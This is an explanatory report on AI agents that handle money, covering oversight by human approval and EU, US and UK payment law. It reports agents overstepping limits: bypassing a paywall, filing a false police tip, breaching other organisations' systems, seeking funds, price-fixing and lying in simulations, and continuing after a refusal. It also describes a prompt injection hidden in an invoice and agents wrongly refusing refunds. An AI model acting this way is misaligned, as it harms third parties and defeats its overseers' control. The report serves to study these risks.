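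According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The case closest to a payment involved vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude gained access, without human authorisation, to a dashboard whose data is normally sold. The data consisted of public totals, and Claude did not read or change anyone's voter registration.

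The seller lost a fee when the agent avoided a payment. No wallet limit could have caught this, because no money moved. Mandates and caps are meant to stop payments that an agent should not make. Sellers that expect agents as customers will have to protect their own goods.

The best-known case fits the idea of persistence less well. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model came across a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions forbade purchases, logins and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude broke a rule if a false tip counts as destructive. Most people would probably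 say it does, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

The tip went to spam and misled no investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after Claude sent it, which would often be soon enough for a card chargeback, but far too late to recover a stablecoin payment from a dishonest seller or to help someone who had been refused a food purchase.

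The October report gives designers a good reason not to rely only on an instruction to stop. It doesn't show that Claude overspends, and its incidents came from evaluations and Anthropic's internal use, not from customers' purchases. Allen and colleagues argue more generally that safeguards inside AI models will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access, and that the surrounding system needs its own defences. Spending limits that a ledger enforces are one such defence, provided they cover total spending as well as each payment.

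Anthropic has changed its training in response. It has also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### When someone misleads the agent

Agents can also lose money by believing the wrong person. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees needed no technical skill to talk it into giving them discount codes and some free goods, and the shop lost money.

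Other agents can mislead an agent too. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a simulation in which several models ran neighbouring vending machines. All of them bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then lowered its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus was partly at fault because it had joined a price-fixing agreement, but it had also relied on a promise that nothing enforced.

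Security researchers have shown that deliberate attacks can succeed as well, including the misuse under valid authorisation that Zhang and colleagues describe.

Making agents more suspicious would help only up to a point. In the vending simulation, Claude Fable 5.2 doubted that the suppliers were real and took customers' complaints for test questions, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. An agent this distrustful would be a poor judge of whether a shopper's complaint was genuine.

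### How often do agents cross limits?

How often agents exceed their limits depends heavily on the circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 percent. The testers had disabled the safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally released models, and a hacking exercise encourages a model to look for ways around barriers, so a shopping agent would probably cross limits much less often.

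*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01 percent of the model's completions, or single responses. An agent may need many responses to finish a task, so the share of tasks with such an attempt can be higher. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent and each task took 100 independent responses, about 1 percent of tasks would include an attempt. For a company running 10,000 tasks a day, that would be about 100 tasks daily, and monitoring can miss some attempts.

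In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review, and in many of the others Claude may have had no opportunity to cause such an incident, so a rate of 4 in 481 million would be misleading.

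In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain funds to pay for a phone number, according to Android Authority. A single attempt doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that withholding a wallet from an agent won't always keep it away from money, since an agent that needs to pay for something may look for a way to do so.

Tests can make agents look better or worse than they would be in real use. Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation and recalled reading the research paper behind it. A model that knows its suppliers are fictional may lie to them more readily than it would to real ones, or it may behave better because it suspects that someone is watching. In the cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard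 or misinterpret evidence that its surroundings were real.

Trials with real money avoid much of this problem. Fable finished twelfth in the simulation but made nearly all the sales in Andon Labs' real-money trial a few weeks later. But these trials are short and small. Each model ran five businesses over three days, so luck could easily account for much of the difference between Astra's average loss and Fable's. Apart from the café, no agent in the table had more than $1,000 of real money per business, so the trials are also weak evidence of how agents would handle a company's payroll.

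The egg purchase is now old evidence about what agents can do. Current models are much less likely to misread a checkout page, and they can sell things to strangers, which Operator could not have managed. The evidence that agents work around limits is more recent, since Qwen 3.8 and Mythos 5 are both 2026 models. Greater ability should reduce misunderstandings, but it could also make agents better at getting around restrictions. Training seems to help, as with Opus 5.5's refusal to fix prices, but GPT-6 Sol's lies show that a new model can behave worse than one already available.

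### Agents that withhold other people's money

In nearly all of these trials, the agent spent its owner's money or tried to earn more. No public study appears to measure how often agents wrongly restrict other people's payments.

In a 2025 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested whether one of ChatGPT's reasoning models could manage a bank's cash during the day. Banks have to decide which payments to send now and which to delay, so that they keep enough money for urgent ones. In simulated scenarios, the model kept sensible reserves and prioritised urgent payments without any special training. This is encouraging, but the model only made recommendations, and the researchers judged them from the bank's side, without measuring how a delay would affect the person waiting for the money.

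In the vending simulation, Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Both models were trying to maximise their own balance, and every refund reduced it. A ministry's agent could have a similar reason to refuse payments if the ministry told it to keep fraud or spending down, even though it would have no profit to protect.

An agent can also refuse for a more innocent reason, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it read the delivery rule literally. An agent that applied a food allowance the same way might reject hot soup because the rule mentioned only groceries. Astra's caution helped it finish first because the ranking counted money lost but not customers turned away. A ministry that judged its agent only by how much fraud it prevented would likewise overlook the people it wrongly refused.

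Agents may also ask someone else to impose a restriction. After Opus 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first. Management never intervened. An AI agent handling the complaint would have had to notice that Sol was at fault.

Financial firms may have better evidence that they haven't published. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which British financial firms reported that 55 percent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. Some of these systems presumably block payments, and their operators may know how many blocks they later reversed. Even that figure would omit wrongful blocks that customers never complained about. Researchers could measure wrongful refusals without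 relying on complaints by testing agents on a large set of purchases whose correct outcomes the researchers already know, including some from shops with outdated registrations or missing records. They could then publish the wrongful refusals alongside the wrongful approvals.

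## Whether people can approve what agents do

AI agents can misread an instruction or work around a limit, so one precaution is to have a person check what they do with money. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from software development, where agents have asked for permission the longest. This evidence is discouraging for one common arrangement, in which a person approves every action just before it happens.

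### Four ways to involve a person

When an agent has a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead unless a supervisor intervenes. People can also approve a rule in advance and let software apply it, or review the agent's actions afterwards.

| | The 200-euro purchase | The food allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The buyer confirms each release of money | An official confirms each refusal before the till displays it |
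| Supervision with power to intervene | The buyer watches the agent and can stop it | An official watches a live list of refusals and can overrule them |
| Approval of the rule in advance | The buyer signs the limits and leaves | An official approves the list of shops and goods |
| Review afterwards | The buyer reads the receipts | An auditor examines last month's refusals |

In AP2's "human present" mode, the user approves the final basket, while the other mode relies on limits that the user signed earlier.

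Developers already depend heavily on people to approve what agents do and check the results. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of existing designs, lists 15 commercial systems that pause an agent to ask for approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems. In that study, 68 percent of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

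### What the person needs

For any of these arrangements to count as oversight, the person needs information, time, competence and the power to refuse.

People who are asked to approve an agent's action often lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A payment prompt that shows an amount and a long blockchain address has the same weakness, because few people can tell whose address it is. Drift's administrators could have refused the bogus transactions, but they didn't have the information that would have led them to do so.

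*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the person approving an action a plain-language summary of it, how hard it would be to undo, and the agent's reason for proposing it. The person should be able to modify the action as well as approve or reject it, and should know what will happen if they don't answer.

People have little time to check an agent's actions when it works quickly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between reading the agent's plan and watching its live actions, and often missed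 actions because the screen changed so quickly.

A competent approver can recognise a wrong result. An official who doesn't know that a grocer has changed its registration number will see nothing odd when an agent refuses a payment to that grocer.

A refusal also has to have an effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, had refused several of an agent's requests, but it continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. Institutions can also weaken the power to refuse. If officials have to write a justification for overruling the agent but can agree with one click, most will probably agree.

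### Should a person approve every irreversible action?

The argument for requiring approval goes roughly like this:

1. Some actions can't be undone, so a mistake in one of them is permanent.
2. Software can recognise these actions beforehand.
3. People have enough time to check them all.
4. A person who checks them will catch a worthwhile share of the mistakes.
5. Waiting for the check does less harm than the mistakes it prevents.
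6. Therefore, a person should approve every irreversible action.

Many permanent mistakes are trivial. A ten-cent stablecoin payment is as hard to reverse as a million-dollar one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by impact as well as reversibility. In its "approval gate", software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

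Software can recognise a final payment fairly easily but is much worse at recognising permanent harm. A gate that checks only the ledger would classify the Friday-evening food refusal as low-risk, because an official could correct it on Monday.

### 138 million payments at ten seconds each

Grigera Naón reported a running total of 138 million x402 payments. If a person spent ten seconds reviewing each one, the review would take about 383,000 hours, or roughly 190 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Many of the payers were probably ordinary scripts, but agents could easily make as many payments.

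At 20 dollars an hour, ten seconds of a reviewer's time costs about 5.6 cents, which is more than many of the payments are worth. The review saves even less than the payment's value, because most payments are correct. It pays for itself only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the payment is a mistake, *d* is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the cost of the review. If 1 percent of payments are mistakes and the reviewer catches half of them, the loss has to exceed about 11 dollars.

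There is also no obvious place to insert the review. Hodge notes that in x402 a hold or a review queue would "have nowhere to sit".

Human review can be worth its cost when transfers are few and large. Suppose a company's agent proposes 40 transfers of 50,000 euros each month. Spending 15 minutes on each takes ten hours, and at 40 euros an hour each review costs 10 euros. If one transfer in 1,000 is wrong, the money can't be recovered, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, each review prevents an average loss of 25 euros.

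A ministry can also afford a careful review before it cuts off someone's benefit. If 50,000 people receive the food allowance and the agent proposes to end it for 200 of them each month, spending half an hour on each case would take an official 100 hours a month. Each review would cost about 20 euros, while the recipient could lose 2,400 euros a year.

Refusals at the till are harder to review. If each holder makes ten purchases a month and the agent refuses 1 percent, there would be 5,000 refusals a month. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. But most refusals would come when people shop, and probably soon after the allowance arrives, so one official working office hours couldn't review them while the holders waited.

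### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

People tend to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough, which researchers call automation bias. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many approval requests.

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether users would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about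 17 percent when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone guarding a company's money. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a reviewer who misses most of those is unlikely to notice a subtly wrong invoice. With a 13.6 percent catch rate in the earlier calculation, a ten-second review is worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeds about 41 dollars.

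Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions during a day of travel, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study compared three arrangements:

- People who approved every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, so ten seconds is a realistic assumption.
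- In another group, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46 percent of them.
- People in the last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Only 40 percent of the unrequested actions were blocked.

The rules performed badly largely because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the people asked to approve every action, 32 percent accepted the purchase of a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, compared with 61 percent of those asked under their own rules.

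Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an offer they hadn't thought of, and nobody was spending real money. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-setting group, which makes the comparison less reliable. But people in all three groups reported high control, including the group that blocked the least.

Confidence was misleading in another experiment too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem or misread evidence that did. In earlier interviews with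 12 regular AI users, one said they checked the system's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job.

The problem with Marta's down jacket purchase was hidden because the payment passed every check. A wrongful refusal to pay for food is obvious to the holder, but to a ministry monitoring its own system, it looks like the rule working normally.

### When more approvals make things worse

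Asking for approval more often can let more mistakes through if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them risky. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57 percent of the risky ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only 64 percent of the actions.

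The simulation's result follows from its assumption about fatigue, so it doesn't show what the best level is for real people. Anthropic's testers got worse as sessions lengthened, which supports the general pattern, but they also missed most of the dangerous commands at the start. Fewer prompts would therefore help less than they do in the simulation, unless the remaining prompts were also better.

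*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study of Claude Code, found that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and instead intervene when necessary. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, as users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they automatically approve everything rises from about 20 percent to over 40 percent, and the share of turns they interrupt rises from about 5 percent to 9 percent. This may be a sensible way to supervise code, which people can often restore from an earlier version, but it is less suited to stablecoin payments, which may be final before the user notices anything wrong.

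People may also review plans more carefully than individual actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they make better safety decisions, since they may reject plans for reasons of taste. A company might get a more careful review by asking its finance manager to approve a weekly plan of 200 payments than by asking about each payment.

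### Officials who review automated decisions

Research on human oversight in public services is mixed. Green's 2022 survey, cited in Dedyaev's *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. It found that this oversight often fails to provide meaningful control, and a reviewer may give a faulty decision more legitimacy instead of correcting it.

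Dedyaev compared the histories of six American systems and concluded that the most important difference was who bore the consequences of errors. Michigan's MiDAS system, which searched for fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Michigan introduced it with one administrative decision, but needed nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse it. A Los Angeles County programme that used predictions to prevent homelessness was designed so that the county bore the consequences of mistakes. Six cases can't establish a general law, but they suggest that a ministry that judges its agent by the fraud it prevents could overlook the harm its errors cause.

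There is also good evidence that officials don't always defer to software. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection workers could see an algorithm's predictions when deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers didn't follow the predictions mechanically, and notes of their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other relevant information. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

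Unlike someone clicking "approve", these workers had to reach a decision themselves, with the prediction as one source of information. A ministry could copy this by showing an official the holder's circumstances and asking for a decision before revealing the agent's recommendation. That would take longer, but it should be manageable for the 200 proposed cut-offs a month.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly they approve requests, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also suggests planting wrong proposals that look harmless, which the software blocks before they take effect. If reviewers approve them all, the agent is in practice working without human approval, even if company policy requires it. A company could plant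 a false invoice. A ministry should also plant wrongful refusals, or its reviewers may learn to look only for fraud.

### Alternatives to approving everything

Several measures need less human attention, but they suit the two running examples differently.

| | The 200-euro purchase | The food allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Value threshold | The agent asks the buyer before releasing more than 50 euros | A poor guide, because a refused 15-euro basket may be dinner |
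| Cumulative cap | The agent stops once the month's purchases reach 300 euros | An official takes over once the agent has refused a set number of payments that day |
| Delay before release | A new seller waits a day for the money | The holder keeps the allowance while an official considers a cut-off |
| Sampled audit | The platform rechecks some deliveries | Auditors recheck some refusals every week |
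| Two-person approval | Too expensive for the sum | Two officials must agree to end an allowance, and either can restore it |
| Second automated check | Another model compares the goods with the order | Another model rechecks a refusal while the holder is still at the till |

A value threshold works when a small share of payments accounts for most of the money. The crypto.news figures suggest that this is true of x402. Because most of its payments are for less than ten cents, a one-dollar threshold would leave fewer than 18 million of the 138 million to review. Reviewing those could still take up to 50,000 hours, so a practical threshold would have to be much higher. Like Marta's 50-euro rule, it would also need a cumulative cap. But a cap on the number of payments has to allow for normal use. Hodge points out that agents make so many small payments that they exceed nearly every count threshold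 while staying below nearly every value threshold.

Auditing a random sample of an agent's decisions takes little work. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake, whether the agent made 10,000 decisions or 138 million. Reviewing the sample at three minutes per decision takes 15 hours. Sampling is much less likely to find rare mistakes. If one decision in 100,000 is wrong, a sample of the same size has only a 0.3 percent chance of including one.

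Auditors should also sample refusals separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 deliveries, a third of the AI judge's refusals were mistakes, so a random sample of 30 refusals would probably include about ten mistaken ones, whereas a random sample of 30 from all deliveries would most likely include none. But finding those ten helps the other wrongly unpaid sellers only if someone then reviews the remaining refusals.

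How well two-person approval works depends on how many mistakes each reviewer catches. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90 percent of mistakes will together catch 99 percent. If each catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, they will together catch about 25 percent. The real figure may be lower because each may assume the other has read the request carefully.

A second automated check doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. People refused only six that it had allowed, so combining the two would have blocked 943. This is strong evidence for using such a check on recognisably dangerous actions, but weaker evidence for using it on ordinary payments, where the mistake may be buying the wrong jacket. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

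An automated check also makes wrongful refusals. According to Cursor's own figures, the coding tool's check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, but only about 7 percent of chats that use it are interrupted, because the agent can often find a safer way to do the work. Someone whose food purchase is refused usually has no alternative. A ministry should therefore use the second check mainly to let through payments that the agent has wrongly refused. If the check approved a purchase that the agent had refused, the payment could go through up to a low limit, and an official could review it later.

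How much human review an agent needs may also depend on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's decisions and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 decisions.

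### Why a delay suits a transfer but not a meal

A delay is useful if the money can wait and someone will use the time to check. Suppose an agent is about to send 50,000 euros to a new supplier. Holding the payment overnight costs about 7 euros in interest at 5 percent a year, and it gives an employee time to call the supplier on a number the company already had. If the call reveals that the account belongs to a thief, the company saves 50,000 euros; otherwise, the supplier gets the money a day later.

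By the same calculation, holding a 20-euro food payment overnight costs less than a third of a cent in interest. But the holder needs the food that evening and may have no other money to buy it with. Interest measures the harm of waiting only for people who can borrow or use savings in the meantime. The possible benefit of holding the payment is also much smaller, since the ministry can lose at most 20 euros on the purchase.

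Delaying the cut-off can protect the allowance holder. For example, the ministry could keep paying the allowance for two weeks after the agent proposes to end it, tell the holder the reason for the proposal, and have an official decide during that time. Even if all 200 proposals a month were correct, the extra payments would come to about 20,000 euros, or 0.2 percent of the 10 million euros the scheme pays out.

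The two cases also need different defaults when nobody responds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't answer, which is right for the 50,000-euro transfer. For food, pausing has the same effect as refusing, so if nobody answers, the purchase should go through, with a cap to limit abuse.

### Limits and recourse instead of approval

Human approval has a weak record, which supports the view that oversight should rest on limits to what agents can do and ways to correct the results. Gong calls the aim "bounded autonomy", which means expanding the range of actions that people can safely delegate rather than maximizing agents' discretion. Mandates and monitoring limit the agent, while escalation to people, recourse and records deal with what goes wrong. People can then focus on setting the limits and on disputed cases, where their attention is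 most valuable.

Critics of relying on limits and recourse can reply that both may miss novel cases. Designers can only write limits against problems they foresee, and recourse usually begins when someone notices a loss and complains. For example, no spending cap covered the invoices that the Qwen agent sent to strangers, and people had to look at what the agent was doing to stop it. An agent that overcharged 100,000 customers by three cents each might never receive a complaint.

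This is a good reason to keep people looking at agents' work, but a weaker one for making them approve each action. A reviewer who sees the three-cent overcharge once, among hundreds of routine prompts, is unlikely to recognise a pattern. Someone who can compare a month of payments has a better chance. Software can help by sending people cases that differ from earlier ones, but it may miss some differences that matter, so some cases should be chosen at random.

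Reviewers would also need time to investigate things that no rule told them to look for. With the food allowance, they could call some holders who had stopped using it, or visit a shop where refusals had suddenly become common. A holder who gave up after two refusals may not have complained, and the ministry's figures would show only that the allowance had cost less that month.

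## Legal responsibility and the right to challenge a decision

If a reviewer doesn't notice that Marta's agent is buying a jacket she didn't want, the law determines who bears the 189-euro loss. When a ministry's agent wrongly refuses a food payment and the reviewer misses the mistake, there is nothing to refund, so the holder needs somebody to change the decision. Different laws cover these two problems, and the law on unwanted payments is much more developed.

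### Unauthorised payments in the EU and the United States

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still governs most payments in the EU. The law firm Ashurst notes that a payment is authorised under PSD2 only if the payer has consented to it. If she did not consent, her bank or card company must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss, or all of it if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. If she did consent, she has no general right to a refund.

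PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must prove her identity in two independent ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint, and the check must be tied to a particular amount and payee. Marta's open mandate fits this rule poorly because it sets only a maximum price. The purchase could skip the check if it were labelled merchant-initiated, a category meant for payments such as subscriptions. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation rules this out, because a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment herself. The label also affects liability, because a payment company that skips a required check generally bears the loss if the payment was unauthorised.

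The new regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, and Parliament still has to vote, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The rules will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news report. That probably means the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The regulation keeps the duty to refund unauthorised payments, but the law firm Freshfields notes that payment companies will be able to defer some refunds for up to 15 business days.

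In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues say in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that it is unresolved whether a consumer who gives an agent access to an account has authorised its transfers. The regulation also doesn't explain what happens if the agent disobeys the consumer.

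Each part of the definition causes difficulty. Software is not a person, so a bank could say that the consumer made the transfer using a tool. If the consumer handed over the means of access, the regulation generally treats transfers made with it as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. A consumer who receives an unwanted jacket has arguably received a benefit. Credit cards come under a separate law with a similar test. Geoffrey Fowler, whose agent bought eggs for 31 dollars, would have had trouble meeting it, because he logged the agent in himself and got the eggs.

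### Does a signed mandate cover everything within its limits?

The shop that sold Marta the down jacket could argue that she consented to the purchase, because she signed a mandate for up to 200 euros and the jacket cost 189.

Pinsent Masons, another law firm, separates the user's initial authorisation from the question of whether each later transaction stays within it. This distinction works well when an agent breaks a spending limit, but the disagreement over the down jacket is about what the initial authorisation contained. The purchase was authorised if only the signed mandate counts, but not if Marta's request for something waterproof counts too.

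Suppose Marta gives an assistant her card and sends him to a shop for a waterproof jacket, but he buys a down one. Under the law on human agents, the shop can generally keep the money because it had no reason to doubt his authority, but Marta may have a claim against him for disobeying her instructions. Similarly, a mandate could bind Marta to an honest shop while leaving open whether the company behind her AI agent owes her anything.

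PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no money of its own and can't be held legally responsible under current US law. Marta would have to claim against the company that supplied the agent, whose terms may exclude liability for her loss. EU courts can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, but she would still have to show that the company did something wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses like hers.

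The shop's argument fails if the shop misled the agent, and may also fail if a thief did. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a small British business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. The owner can reply that permission to settle an invoice doesn't cover obeying instructions that a criminal hid in it.

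British law has a separate refund scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. It covers very small businesses, but its definition refers to someone who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer". RUSI notes that the rules don't say how this applies when the fraudster deceives software. The owner could therefore be refused a refund under the other scheme because the payment was authorised, and under this one because the fraudster deceived software rather than a person.

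A mandate also doesn't settle every question of proof. Under PSD2, a record that someone used the customer's card or app does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and can prove it. Those details would not identify the down jacket as a mistake. The bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

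It therefore seems reasonable to hold Marta to her mandate when the shop is honest, but not to treat her signature as a waiver of claims against the agent's supplier or a fraudster. EU consumer law offers a simpler solution for the jacket, because she can return most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Concert tickets for a fixed date are an exception, so she could lose more money if the agent misunderstood "close to the main stage".

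### When software makes a mistake

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, published in 1999 and since adopted by nearly every US state, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knows about it at the time.

The Act also lets a person cancel some transactions made by mistake. Suppose Marta accidentally orders eleven jackets from a shop's automated system, and the system gives her no chance to correct the number. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not benefited from them. This rule covers only mistakes that a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't help someone whose own agent makes the mistake. The drafters' notes describe a program as a tool whose user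 is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, is the best-known case on mistakes between trading programs. B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its system off from outside price data, and few orders remained on the exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when his software couldn't find enough orders to calculate a price. Quoine's software automatically sold some customers' collateral to close their loss-making positions, and the trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

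Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had traded under a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The programs had no knowledge, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He hadn't known that such a mistake would occur or set out to exploit one, so the contracts stood. Quoine was liable for breaching its terms, under which completed trades were irreversible. Its technical ability to reverse the trades had not given it the right to do so, and anyone who holds an emergency power over other people's payments could face the same problem.

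The test is harder to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's programmer typed in the fallback price, but nobody writes down each price that an agent built on a language model might accept. The company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the user who gave it instructions all influence the result, and perhaps none foresees it. The trial judge stressed that the programs did only what their programmers told them, and suggested that the law might develop differently for AI.

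One judge dissented on appeal and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised an obvious mistake. That approach suits AI agents better because it doesn't require finding a person who decided on the price. The agent's records might matter too. If they show that it identified a price as an obvious error and bought anyway, its owner would have difficulty claiming that the bargain was innocent.

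### Challenging a refusal

None of this helps the holder of the 200-euro food allowance when the till refuses a payment. PSD2 provides some help by requiring a payment company that refuses an order to tell the customer and, where possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind it. That could resolve the case of the shop with an outdated registration number, but it is less useful when the facts are right and the holder thinks hot soup should count as food.

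Three other EU laws bear on automated restrictions, but the one written specifically for AI offers the least at present.

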